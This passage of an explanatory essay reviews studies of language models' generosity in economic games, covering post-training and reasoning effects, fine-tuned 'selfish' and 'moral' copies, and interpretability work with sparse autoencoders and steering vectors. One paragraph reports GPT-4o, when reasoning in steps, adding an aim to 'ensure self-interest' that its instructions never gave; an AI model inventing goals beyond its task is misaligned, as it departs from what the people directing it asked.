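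Newly invented games are a harder test. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) started with the 11-20 game, where GPT-4o without special instructions asked for 19 in 87% of runs. They wrote ten prompts, most of which told the model how many steps ahead to think, and mixed them in the proportions that best fitted 108 human choices in that game. They then designed four new games, with requests from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, and had the models play before collecting answers from 955 people. The mixture's prediction errors were 53 to 73% smaller than those of GPT-4o without special instructions.

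Manning and Horton also built a set of prompts that each told the model always to pick one particular number. A mixture of these prompts matched the original human results perfectly, but it mostly predicted results in variants of the game no better than plain GPT-4o. A perfect match on one game can therefore come from copying its results, which becomes clear when the rules change.

In a much larger test, they varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it to create 883,320 different games, some rewarding cooperation and others competition. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and had about 4,500 people play them. On average, the mixture assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as plain GPT-4o did. But for four of the eleven bonus rules, it was not significantly better than assuming that people were equally likely to choose any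 number.

Manning and Horton compared GPT-4o's choices with people's in six dictator choices from Charness and Rabin's experiment. Without any added description of the player, the model's share of choices for a given option differed from the human share by 42 percentage points on average. They then wrote prompts that rated, from 1 to 10, how much a player cared about the total payoff, their own payoff and inequality. The best combination of ratings cut the average error to 20 points. Ratings for liking a particular television show, enthusiasm about taxidermy and swimming ability did not reduce the error. The prompts based on social preferences also improved predictions of how 494 people played eight new three-player games.

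GPT-4o could not have memorized the results of games that did not yet exist, so it must have learned something general about how people with different aims behave. But it predicted people's choices well only when the prompt told it what kind of person to be. Without such instructions, its answers were poor predictions in both familiar and new games, which is further evidence against the claim that models answer as a typical person would.

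Horton's defence is convincing for his purpose of predicting people. (Both authors have a financial interest in a company whose software runs such simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic.) The defence is less relevant to whether a model's generosity involves concern for the other player. A student who understands fairness can work out the fair split in a game they have never seen without caring whether anyone receives it. Success in new games is evidence against a model repeating memorised results, but the model could be applying a learned norm or acting out of concern.

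### Changing the stakes, the opponent and the payoffs

Models also change their answers in ways that no single published result would predict. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, DeepSeek-R1's offers to another AI shrank sharply as the pot grew, while its offers to people did not. Models could not have copied this pattern from the classic experiments, which were between people. Polachek and colleagues' models were given the instructions used in the Indian villages, but only one model lowered its offers each time the pot grew.

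This rules out a model storing one answer for each game and repeating it, but not a looser kind of copying in which the details of the prompt affect which text the model draws on. For instance, a large sum may evoke text about business negotiations, and a small one text about sharing among friends. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", which looks more like an effect of associated text than a considered response to the situation.

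Text can also change a model's play in ways that don't simply follow the text's message. Kumar and colleagues retrained two copies of Qwen3-32B, and both sent more than the original model to partners with no record. The copy trained on text about exploitative users did so even though it scored lower on a questionnaire about trust. But in OLMo, the documents about exploitative users reduced the amount sent to an unfamiliar person from $2.30 to $1.10. If the models had merely learned that people exploit one another, both OLMo and that copy of Qwen should have sent less.

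Changing only the description of a game is a more direct test, because a player who cares about the payoffs should recognise the same choice when it is described differently. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure this in seven tasks, including all three games about dividing money. The method fits a formula to a model's choices under several descriptions, then tests how well it predicts choices under a new description, compared with a formula fitted to the new description directly. The less accurate the first formula is by comparison, the more the model's behaviour depends on the wording. Cook and colleagues' currency exchange experiment suggests that the loss of accuracy could be large, since most of their models gave much less when the dictator game looked like a sale.

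Bin Tareaf goes further and changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is no longer profitable. In the 11-20 game, the bonus goes to a player who asks for more than the other instead of less, so a model that had only learned to undercut would make a mistake. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer receives 40 points. The model faces a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, so it has to decide on offers both above and below 40.

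If a responder gets 40 points for refusing, one who wants the most points should refuse an offer of 37 out of 100. Most people would accept that offer in the ordinary game, so a model that accepts it here could be repeating the usual human answer. But if the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, a kind responder might also accept, because refusing would gain the responder 3 points and deprive the proposer of 63. An offer of 10 makes the choice harder for a kind responder, because accepting means giving up 30 points so that the proposer gets 90. People often refuse such an offer in the ordinary game, so a model that repeated the human answer would probably refuse it, as would a selfish one. A model that accepted both offers would be hard to explain by selfishness or memory of how people play, though it might be following the textbook rule that a responder should accept anything above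 zero.

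## Does post-training make models more generous or less?

A common explanation for generous chatbots is that their developers trained them to be agreeable. A model would give away half of $10, much as it answers politely, because people liked such answers during post-training. If the generosity comes from post-training and not from human text alone, researchers should find that a post-trained model gives more than the base model it came from.

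### From ratings to equal splits

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, describe how this could happen. Raters tend to approve of fair, cooperative and socially acceptable answers, so training on their ratings makes such answers more probable. A common form of this training also penalises the model for moving too far from its base version. In that case, the ideal result is

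new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / τ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger τ (tau) keeps the trained model closer to its base version. Suppose a base model with $10 to divide keeps everything 40% of the time, gives $3 30% of the time and gives half 30% of the time, and that these answers get rewards of 0, 1 and 2 based on raters' preferences. The trained model then gives half about 65% of the time with a τ of 1, and about 98% of the time with a τ of 0.25. This kind of training could explain both why models give more than people and why they give the same amount so often.

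The raters' preferences, not the formula, determine which answers earn the reward. If they preferred shrewd answers, the same training would push the model towards giving nothing. Raters also mostly judge replies to ordinary requests, so a learned tendency to give fair-sounding answers would have to carry over to games about money.

Several teams propose this explanation, but they tested only finished models, so they could not see what the training had changed. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training with human ratings over-corrects for politeness in some models, which would explain offers of more than half. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, think that such training emphasises the cooperative responses among the many kinds found in human text. Gu and the teams led by Cook and Capraro make similar suggestions. Post-training does not always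 produce generosity, since GPT-5 mini is also post-trained and offered only 7.5% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment.

Some of the earliest evidence only partly fits the explanation. In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich tested several OpenAI models in late 2022 and early 2023. In one task, the model chose its own payoff from a range. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, picked the largest payoff in 92% of trials, and no other model did so in most trials. It was also the most generous dictator, sharing about as much as people do. Its gifts therefore did not come from an inability to identify the larger payoff. However, it gave substantially less to the human experimenter or a charity than to another AI, which is odd for a model that has learned to please people. The models also differed in size, so comparing them cannot isolate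 the effect of training.

### The same model before and after post-training

The most direct test is to have a base model and its post-trained versions play the same game. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven families of small open models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters). Each family had a base model, a version trained on examples of good answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Each model played copies of itself for 200 rounds. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99% and showed up to 40 earlier rounds. The table gives the share of cooperative choices, averaged over the seven families and four payoff settings.

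| Cooperative choice | Base model | Trained on examples | Also trained on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a cost to benefit two others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Contribute to a common fund | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer when one volunteer is enough | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

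Post-training made the models less cooperative in all of these games, the opposite of what the common explanation predicts. It also made them less cooperative on average in a trust game with one investor and two trustees.

The first row is the closest to the dictator game, because a player gives up points so that others receive some. But the base models' figure of 54% may not reflect generosity, since a model choosing at random between the two options would cooperate half the time. The base models also gave up points equally often whether the others gained 1.1 or 2.4 times the amount given up, as random choice would predict. Their choices were not random in every game, since they volunteered 81% of the time when it took fewer points and 70% when it took more. Still, some of the fall after post-training may come from models starting to respond to the points they lose by cooperating. In the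 common fund game, contributions by models from either stage of post-training dropped by about 10 percentage points across the range of payoffs, compared with 3 for the base models.

When Liu and colleagues showed models in a repeated game 40 earlier rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in those trained on examples and 11 in the final versions. A model that stops cooperating after a bad round gives its partner a reason to stop too, and bad rounds stay visible for longer in a long record. These results are therefore weak evidence of what the same models would give a stranger in a single game.

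For single decisions, Liu and colleagues compared the two post-trained versions. If the common explanation is right, generosity should rise in the last stage, because that is usually when human raters, or models that stand in for them, are introduced. Contributions to the common fund did rise by 8.6 percentage points, but paying to benefit others fell by 1.7 points and cooperation in the trust game fell by 3.9. These declines were small compared with the differences between model families. In one family, the researchers followed seven stages of training and found that a late stage, which rewarded the model for following instructions, raised cooperation again. The effect of post-training therefore depends on what each stage rewards.

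### What post-trained models predict

Shapira and colleagues compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predict people's decisions in games. They did not test how the models themselves play. They gave each model the record of a game up to a person's decision and measured the probability it assigned to each option. One of the games was a multi-round version of the ultimatum game, in which two players take turns proposing how to split money that loses value each round.

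Base models predicted people's choices better than post-trained models did in 75 of 79 valid comparisons in this bargaining game, and in 213 of 235 across all the repeated games. But in the first round of bargaining, when the players had no history, post-trained models predicted better in 61 comparisons and base models in 32. Post-trained models also did better in a separate set of one-shot games, by 57 comparisons to 14. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches a model what people approve of, which helps it predict simple decisions but not retaliation or bluffing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reach a similar general conclusion in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

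Approval does not quite describe the one-shot result. The post-trained models' predictions correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium, the game-theory solution for rational players, than the base models' did (0.41 compared with 0.28). In the dictator game, that solution is to give nothing, while people approve of giving half. Post-training seems to strengthen both standards, and this account does not let us predict which one a model will follow in a given game. GPT-4, for example, followed one as a dictator and the other as a responder.

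### Does reasoning make models greedier?

Li and Shirado compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same companies, running each game 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can give them to the other, who receives double. In the common fund game, four players each have 100 points, and the experimenter doubles their contributions and divides the total equally among them.

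| Models, without → with reasoning | Dictator gift | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to the common fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

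The reasoning models gave less in every game, but "greed" is a poor description of their play in the dictator game, where their average gifts ranged from 28 to 42% and even the lowest was close to the human average. o1 gave nothing in 16 of 100 trials, and its average and standard deviation fit only if it gave half in the other 84. Reasoning lowered o1's average by occasionally switching its answer from half to nothing, rather than by making every gift slightly smaller.

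Cooperation fell sharply in the games where a player has to calculate which choice earns more. A player who contributes 100 points to the common fund gets 50 back, whatever the others do, so simple arithmetic is enough to see that keeping the points leaves the player with more. A dictator already knows that giving costs money, so further calculation adds nothing. Before any reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 gave almost half as a dictator but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, which is hard to explain by agreeableness.

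The two models in most pairs differ in training as well as in whether they reason, so the table cannot separate the effects of the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same model can answer with or without extended thinking. With extended thinking, it still cooperated in more than 90% of trials in both the prisoner's dilemma and the common fund game. Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to reason in steps, which does not change its training. Its contributions to the common fund fell from 96% with one step to 33% with 15. Reasoning can therefore reduce cooperation without any new training, partly by introducing an aim the model was not given. In one trial, GPT-4o's plan ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", although the game's instructions had not told it to maximise its points.

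The effect on punishing low offers was less consistent. The minimum offer o1 would accept averaged 7% of the pot, slightly below GPT-4o's 10%. But DeepSeek-R1's minimum was 22%, compared with 10% for DeepSeek-V3. R1's result doesn't fit the idea that reasoning simply makes models more selfish, which would be expected to lower the minimum.

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 experiment by David Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided quickly contributed more to a common fund. Other researchers dispute whether the human results show that deliberation makes people less generous. There is some evidence against that idea in models too. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the activity patterns linked to words about fairness in Llama 3.1 8B were also more active in multi-step reasoning tasks.

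Results from later models are mixed. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, sent or returned money in a trust game, or offered an equal split in an ultimatum game. In Cook's experiment, Phi 4 Reasoning was about as generous to a stranger as the ordinary Phi 4, but it advised Player A to give away much less.

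Newer models also differ widely. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in games where Claude Opus 4.6 usually did. Both can reason at length, so that ability alone does not determine how a current model plays. To measure the effect of reasoning, researchers would need to switch it on and off in one of these models, as Li and Shirado did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Training a model to be selfish or moral

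Lu and colleagues tried to install preferences directly. They trained two copies of GPT-4o (August 2024 version), each on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. The examples for one copy chose whatever earned it the most points. Those for the other followed a rule inspired by Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act as they could want everyone to act:

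U = (1 − κ) × own payoff against the expected partner + κ × own payoff if the partner played the same way

The researchers set κ (kappa) to 0.5. The formula has no term for the partner's payoff, so this "moral" player does not value the partner's money. It cooperates because it would do badly if everyone behaved selfishly.

They then tested the copies on the training game and on simple trust and ultimatum games, with 50 sessions for each set of payoffs. The human figures come from 112 people in an earlier experiment.

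| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after the partner has | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: sends the money | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

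The training worked in the game that supplied the examples, where four hundred of them turned a model that almost always repaid cooperation into one that never did. Lu and colleagues had first tried describing the selfish and moral characters in the prompt, but the model still cooperated often with either description.

In the other games, the selfish copy did not behave selfishly. As a trustee, it returned money more often than people did, although a selfish player would keep everything. For each possible size of the return, it gave the money back more often when keeping it was worth 90 points than when it was worth 80. As a responder, it refused every offer of 15 points out of 100, even though refusing left it with 10. People accepted that offer 81% of the time. Its equal splits as a proposer do make sense for a selfish player, because it expected responders to refuse most unequal offers.

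The moral copy also didn't follow the preference that generated its training examples. Lu and colleagues explain that a player who follows the Kantian rule would offer an unequal split and accept any offer, because they expect to be proposer as often as responder. The moral copy always offered an equal split and refused about half of the unequal offers, as a person who cares about fairness might.

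The same thing happened when Lu and colleagues asked the models about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or 20 pedestrians. The selfish copy rated its likelihood of buying a car that saves the most lives at 87.5 out of 100 when it was riding with a coworker and 20 when it was riding with a family member. The researchers regard this as self-interest responding to personal stakes, but the model would be a passenger in both cases, so a selfish buyer should want the car that protects its passengers. The selfish copy gave that car a rating of 1 with a coworker and 0 with a family member, while people gave it ratings of more than 40.

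In another test, two copies of the same model set prices as rival firms. Under instructions that encouraged competition, the moral copies often charged slightly less than the competitive price of 1.47. The Kantian formula should have raised their prices, because it gives weight to the case where both firms charge the same, and in that case each earns most at the monopoly price of 1.93. Low prices benefit customers, but the formula doesn't take customers into account. The moral copies seem to have learned a general idea of being good from examples meant to teach something narrower.

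Lu and colleagues present all these results as a proof of concept, since they come from one model and a small set of examples. The results still show that training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the game it was trained on, without giving it the preference the trainers intended.

### Could a trained motive still be a motive?

The experiment, in which 400 examples reversed a model's behaviour, supports only the claim that training can cause or remove that behaviour. It does not establish whether concern for others lay behind it. Human generosity is also at least partly learned, and Li and Shirado compare the training of models with the way children learn cooperative habits through socialisation. A woman whose parents praised her for sharing may now share because she cares about the other person, and the praise does not make her concern any less real.

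People's values, unlike the model's behavior, do not reverse after a few hundred examples, which suggests that any motive the model had was shallow. Yet magnetic pulses in Knoch's experiment made responders accept unfair offers within a single session, and nobody concludes that the men had never minded unfairness. Training also alters the model, so the copy that defects may have different motives from the original. The evidence against a motive is stronger when an unaltered model changes its gift because the prompt uses "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

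Approval can teach several different things. A child who is praised for sharing may come to care about the other child, to follow a rule about sharing, or to want more praise. Raters who see only the answer "half" give it the same rating whichever motive produced it, so training on their ratings rewards all three equally.

Researchers could separate these lessons with a game in which the fair-sounding answer is bad for the recipient. If a dictator has $10 and any recipient who gets exactly half must pay a $4 fee, an equal split leaves the recipient with $1. A gift of $4 leaves them with $4 and costs the dictator less. A model that cares about the recipient would avoid giving half, while one that has learned to say "half" would give it anyway. A model that seeks approval might also avoid giving half, but only if it expected its judges to notice the fee, so researchers would also have to vary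 whether it expects this.

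## What happens inside a model when it chooses to share?

Different calculations can lead a model to answer "half", so some researchers have studied the calculations that come before the answer. They use open-weight models because anyone running one can record its internal activity, change part of that activity, and see whether the model then gives more or less.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

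Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Its 32 layers add to these numbers in turn, so a change at one layer carries over to the later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

Individual numbers in the list rarely mean anything on their own, because the model mixes many signals together. Researchers separate the signals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of patterns, known as features:

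h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, each d is a fixed pattern across that list, each f measures how strongly the pattern is present, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is "sparse" because nearly all the f values are zero for any one text. Researchers guess a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it or from the words it makes more probable.

An active feature need not influence the answer. To find out whether it does, researchers can use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy the values of some features from one run into the other, leave everything else alone, and see how the answer changes. They can also add a steering vector v to the activity:

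h′ = h + αv

Researchers usually compute v by subtracting the model's average activity on one kind of text, such as selfish answers, from its average activity on another, such as generous ones. α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. Like the magnetic pulses in Knoch's experiment on human responders, both methods can show that a change in activity causes a change in behaviour.

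### "Generous" or "selfish"

Zhang and colleagues used all of these methods on the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model how many dollars out of 100 it would give to another player, using two prompts that differed only in whether they called it "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". They averaged the amounts in the ten most probable next tokens, weighted by probability, instead of collecting many answers. The model gave 49.1% as a generous decision maker, 22.1% as a selfish one, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.

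The word "generous" raised giving by only 2.7 percentage points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3, so "selfish" accounts for about nine tenths of the difference between the two prompts. Anything researchers build from this contrast will mostly describe how the model moves away from its usual near-equal split when told to be selfish.

To find the features involved, Zhang and colleagues compared the model's activity at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer. They scored each feature by how closely its pattern lined up with the difference:

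A = (h_generous − h_selfish) · d

They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, reworded the task, or used the words "prosocial" and "egoistic". From about 8.4 million features, they kept only those that were active in every pair and always pointed the same way, then took the 2,048 with the highest scores. Most of these were in the middle layers.

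Next, they gave the model 90 questions that need a quick judgment, such as whether a film review is positive, and 90 that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics problems. They labelled 328 of the features as reasoning features and 327 as quick-judgment features, depending on which questions activated them more, and left the other 1,393 unlabelled. They call the reasoning features System 2 and the quick-judgment features System 1, after a theory of human thinking.

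The reasoning features had by far the largest effect. When the researchers ran the generous prompt but gave these features the values they had under the selfish prompt, the average gift fell by 10.3 points, or 38% of the difference in gifts between the two prompts. Swapping the quick-judgment features instead lowered the gift by 1.0 point, and swapping an equally large random set of unlabelled features lowered it by 0.6. Swaps in the opposite direction raised gifts under the selfish prompt in a similar pattern.

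The random set's result matters because Zhang and colleagues had selected all 2,048 features for differing between the prompts. If differing were enough for a feature to change the gift, the random set should have had about as much influence as the others.

### What do the features represent?

Zhang and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each feature makes most probable and matched them against a list of words. They classed a feature as fairness-related if its tokens included words such as "fair", "half", "middle", "split" or "50", and as self-interested if they included words such as "keep", "zero", "low" or "bottom". Swapping features from either group changed the gifts substantially, while swapping features tied to emotional words, such as "hate" or "happy", had little effect.

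The words these features promote don't fully support their labels. One of the fairness features promotes "middle", "central" and the Czech word for "middle", and one of the self-interested features promotes "bottom", "worse" and "worst". Such features may represent amounts or positions in general rather than how one person treats another. The researchers also measured them just before the model wrote a number, when its activity would probably already contain that number.

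The same doubt applies to the finding that fairness features are mostly reasoning features. One of the mathematics problems is about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, so a feature for "half" would be active there as well as in an even split. Zhang and colleagues note that the finding is consistent with theories that human altruism requires self-control.

### The same vector in other games

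The researchers then combined the 655 labelled features into one steering vector by multiplying each feature's pattern by the difference in its activity between the two prompts and adding up the results:

v = Σ (f_generous − f_selfish) · d

The researchers added this vector while the model answered a prompt that contained neither persona word. Positive strengths moved gifts towards an equal split, and negative strengths moved them towards zero.

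The vector also worked in games that were not used to build it. Positive steering raised dictator gifts when the recipient got a quarter of each dollar or four times as much, and it raised ultimatum offers and contributions to a common fund. In the trust game, positive steering raised the average investment from 16.4% of the money to 43.2%, and negative steering reduced it to 2.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model partly relies on the same internal representations in all these games. The transfer is good evidence for that, but it doesn't show what the representations are about.

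The trust game results don't look much like inequality aversion. As in the tripled dictator game, an investor who expects nothing back makes the payoffs equal by sending a quarter of the money. An inequality-averse investor would send 43.2% only if it expected the trustee to return a lot.

The unsteered model's choices are also odd for a player with a steady concern for others. It gave away nearly half of its money as a dictator, when the recipient got one dollar for each dollar given, but sent only 16.4% as an investor, when the other player got three dollars for each dollar sent and might have returned some.

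### Kindness, an even split or a larger number?

Since the vector comes from two persona words, it may only encode an instruction to play a generous or a selfish character. Steering would then have much the same effect as adding one of those words to the prompt, and would show how the model follows such an instruction but not why it gives 46.4% without one.

The ultimatum game provides the clearest evidence against interpreting the vector as kindness. Positive steering raised the smallest offer the model would accept as a responder, and negative steering lowered it. Concern for the proposer would have lowered this minimum, because the proposer loses the larger share when a low offer is refused. A norm of equal division would raise it, because a responder who follows that norm expects half.

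The prompt in each of these games asked for a number, and positive steering raised it, so the vector might simply push the model towards larger numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three puzzles that have numerical answers but involve no sharing. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball, so the ball costs $1. Steering hardly changed the model's answers to these puzzles.

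This placebo test is evidence against the possibility that the vector simply raises every number the model writes. It is also weak evidence against the possibility that the vector makes the model halve whatever it is given. In another of the puzzles, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in eight days, and the model has to say when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is day seven, but halving eight gives the tempting wrong answer of four. However, a model that is confident of a puzzle's one correct answer may keep that answer under a push that would change its choice in a game, where many amounts are reasonable.

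A better comparison would ask the model to divide money when nobody else is involved. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tasks, which test the interpretation more severely than the puzzles do. In one, the model divided $100 between cash and a gamble with equal chances of doubling the money or losing it. In the other, it divided $100 between today and an investment that pays 10% after a year. They plot the results in a supplement, but in the main text they report no effect sizes and draw no conclusions from them. Even a clear effect would be open to argument, because people's social preferences are correlated with their attitudes to risk and delay, which is why the researchers chose these tasks.

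The table shows what we would expect if positive steering strengthened only one thing.

| What steering strengthens | Responder's minimum acceptable offer | Amount a dictator keeps, when asked for that amount | Amount put into the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other player | Falls | Falls | No change |
| A norm of equal division between people | Moves towards half | Moves towards half | No change |
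| A habit of halving any sum | Moves towards half | Moves towards half | Moves towards half |
| A preference for larger numbers | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The higher minimum offers fit every explanation in the table except concern for the other player. Zhang and colleagues' dictator prompts all asked how much to give the other player. Asking how much to keep would be a simple way to test the preference for larger numbers, because a generous dictator would then have to write a smaller number.

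### Vectors built from a model's own choices

Researchers can avoid persona words by comparing trials in which the model gave money with trials in which it did not. Ma (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, using a simpler version of the game from Ma's study of personas, with $20 to share. The prompts randomly varied the age and sex assigned to the model, whether it could also take money, and whether it would meet the recipient afterwards. The model calculated the payoffs correctly in 571 of 1,000 trials. In 65% of those it gave half the $20, and in the rest it gave nothing.

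Ma subtracted the model's activity when it gave nothing from its activity when it gave $10, which produced a decision vector, v_D. Ma also built a vector for each circumstance, for example by subtracting the average activity for male personas from that for female ones. After removing any overlap with the other circumstances, Ma kept only the part of each vector that lay along the decision vector:

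p = (v · v_D / ‖v_D‖²) v_D

Ma then added multiples of p to the model's activity and reports that this can substantially change how a circumstance relates to the model's decisions.

The brackets in the formula work out to a single number, so p is always a multiple of the decision vector. At any one layer, the vectors for being female and for meeting the recipient therefore differ only in size and sign after Ma applies the formula. Adding either one pushes the model along the line between giving nothing and giving $10. The experiment can show that moving the model along this line affects its gifts, but it can't show that the model's representation of sex or of a future meeting does.

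The decision vector may also partly reflect the instructions the model was given. Ma assigned the circumstances at random, but the model made the choices, and it may have more often chosen to give nothing when it could also take money. The vector would then include some of the difference between instructions with and without that option. In Ma's results, the option to take money overlaps with the decision vector much more than the other circumstances do, so much that Ma plots the others again without it.

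In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, as a responder in the ultimatum game. Without steering, it accepted offers of about 30 tokens or more out of 100. When the prompt gave it an altruistic persona, it accepted offers of only 10.

Fan and colleagues count accepting an offer as altruism, but Zhang and colleagues' vector, which is supposed to run from selfish to generous, made the smaller Llama demand more as a responder. The two teams therefore link generosity to opposite changes in the same role. The models differ, but a simple check would be to tell the smaller Llama that it is a generous responder. If this lowers the minimum offer it accepts, while the vector built from the word "generous" raises it, then the vector does not represent the model's concept of generosity.

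To build their own vector, Fan and colleagues trained a probe, a formula that reads a trait from the model's activity:

score = w · h + b

The researchers trained a probe, with weights w and bias b, to give a high score when the model accepted an offer and a low score when it refused one. They then used w as a steering vector and could shift the point at which the model began to accept, with targets from 30 to 60 tokens. However, the model mostly accepted large offers and refused small ones, so a probe could separate the two groups by offer size alone. Steering along w might then work by making the model represent an offer of 20 as a larger one, without changing how it treats the proposer.

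The team also used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were most active when the model chose without steering. The top three concerned payoffs in social situations, game theory, and the language of offers and counteroffers. The list also included a feature for descriptions of research experiments, unsurprisingly, since the prompt names the ultimatum game and calls it an experiment. A feature labelled "altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions" appeared on the list only after the researchers boosted it.

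More generally, boosting a feature through steering may change a model's answer even if that feature contributes little to its ordinary choices. Fan and colleagues also warn that features are not perfectly separate, so boosting one can activate others, and that too much steering produces nonsense. In this game, steering had no clear advantage over a good prompt. Prompting with worked examples that included written reasoning raised the acceptance point from about 10 tokens to about 40.

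### Vectors built outside the game

A vector that comes from a different situation is less likely to contain the answer to the dictator game. Cook and colleagues built their "control vector" from the version of the game disguised as a currency trade. They told the model in one set of prompts that it was "a rationally optimizing agent" and in another that it was "a fair and equitable agent", then took the difference between the model's internal activity under the two sets. They added multiples of this difference while the model played the ordinary dictator game, and collected about 100 answers at each strength.

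Steering towards "rationally optimizing" moved offers towards zero, and steering towards "fair and equitable" moved them towards half. Gemma 3, which offered nothing without steering, also moved towards half, but only at extreme steering strengths. The same vector had only slight effects in the currency trade. It evidently captures something that applies to both descriptions of the game, but it again comes from a pair of persona phrases, and "fair and equitable" implies an even split. Cook and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a model connects fairness with dividing money equally, but little evidence that the idea of fairness produces the equal splits the model makes without steering.

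Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, derived a vector from scenarios less like the games. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as giving to charity, helping coworkers and volunteering, both under instructions that encouraged altruism and under instructions that encouraged self-interest. The vector was the average difference in the model's activity between the two conditions. In the dictator game, it raised the average gift from $15 to $55 out of $100.

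This result is harder to explain by a norm of equal division, because an average of $55 requires some gifts above half. A preference for larger numbers is also a less natural explanation, because the dilemmas were not about choosing an amount in a game. But the vector still comes from instructions, and a character told to be altruistic might well give away more than half.

Moderate steering in the opposite direction made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering in that direction raised its gifts again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be two ends of one scale inside the model. If so, their vector and the one from Zhang and colleagues could represent different things. Qwen's activity without instructions resembled its activity when told to be selfish, so the contrast mostly reflects the effect of telling it to be altruistic, whereas in Llama it mostly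 reflects the effect of the selfish instruction.

The vector also changed the model's language, sometimes more than its choices. At the strength that produced gifts of $55, the word "kind" appeared about once per answer, compared with once in 50 answers without steering. In a game where the model decides how much to compensate another player for a $100 loss it caused, the strongest steering tripled the altruism ratings that another model gave its answers, but increased the payment by only half. A vector for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving in its explanations but send less to a trust game partner who had betrayed it. Rating what a model writes is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much it transfers.

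Sun and Zhang built a separate vector for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about other players more than the altruism vector did, so the two vectors are at least partly distinct. This distinction matters in the trust game because Llama's larger investments could reflect either more generosity or a higher expected return. Asking the steered model to predict how much the trustee would send back would help distinguish these explanations.

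### What would strengthen the case

A vector would be more convincing if it came from material without persona words, instructions or sums of money. For example, researchers could record a model's activity on stories in which someone notices another person's need and helps, then compare it with activity on similar stories in which they notice the need but walk away. If a vector from these stories raised dictator gifts, lowered the minimum acceptable offer and did not change choices about gambles, a norm of equal division would no longer explain the results. The vector should also lead a dictator to avoid an equal split when it would leave the recipient worse off.

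Such a vector could still describe what the model knows about kind people without having much influence on its ordinary choices. To test that, researchers would have to remove the pattern instead of adding more of it. If v̂ is the steering vector scaled to a length of one, this calculation removes whatever part of the activity lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

Zhang and colleagues' negative steering differs from removing the generous pattern, because it pushes the model towards selfishness whether or not the model was using that pattern. If researchers removed the pattern and Llama still gave about 46%, its usual gift would have to come from something else. If the gift fell while the model's arithmetic and other answers stayed the same, the pattern would be part of what normally produces the gift. Researchers would then need to trace which parts of the prompt activate the pattern and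 how it leads to a number. Zhang and colleagues have not traced this, and they leave open whether the features come from the training text, the model's size or its design.

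## Does the generosity hold when something is at stake?

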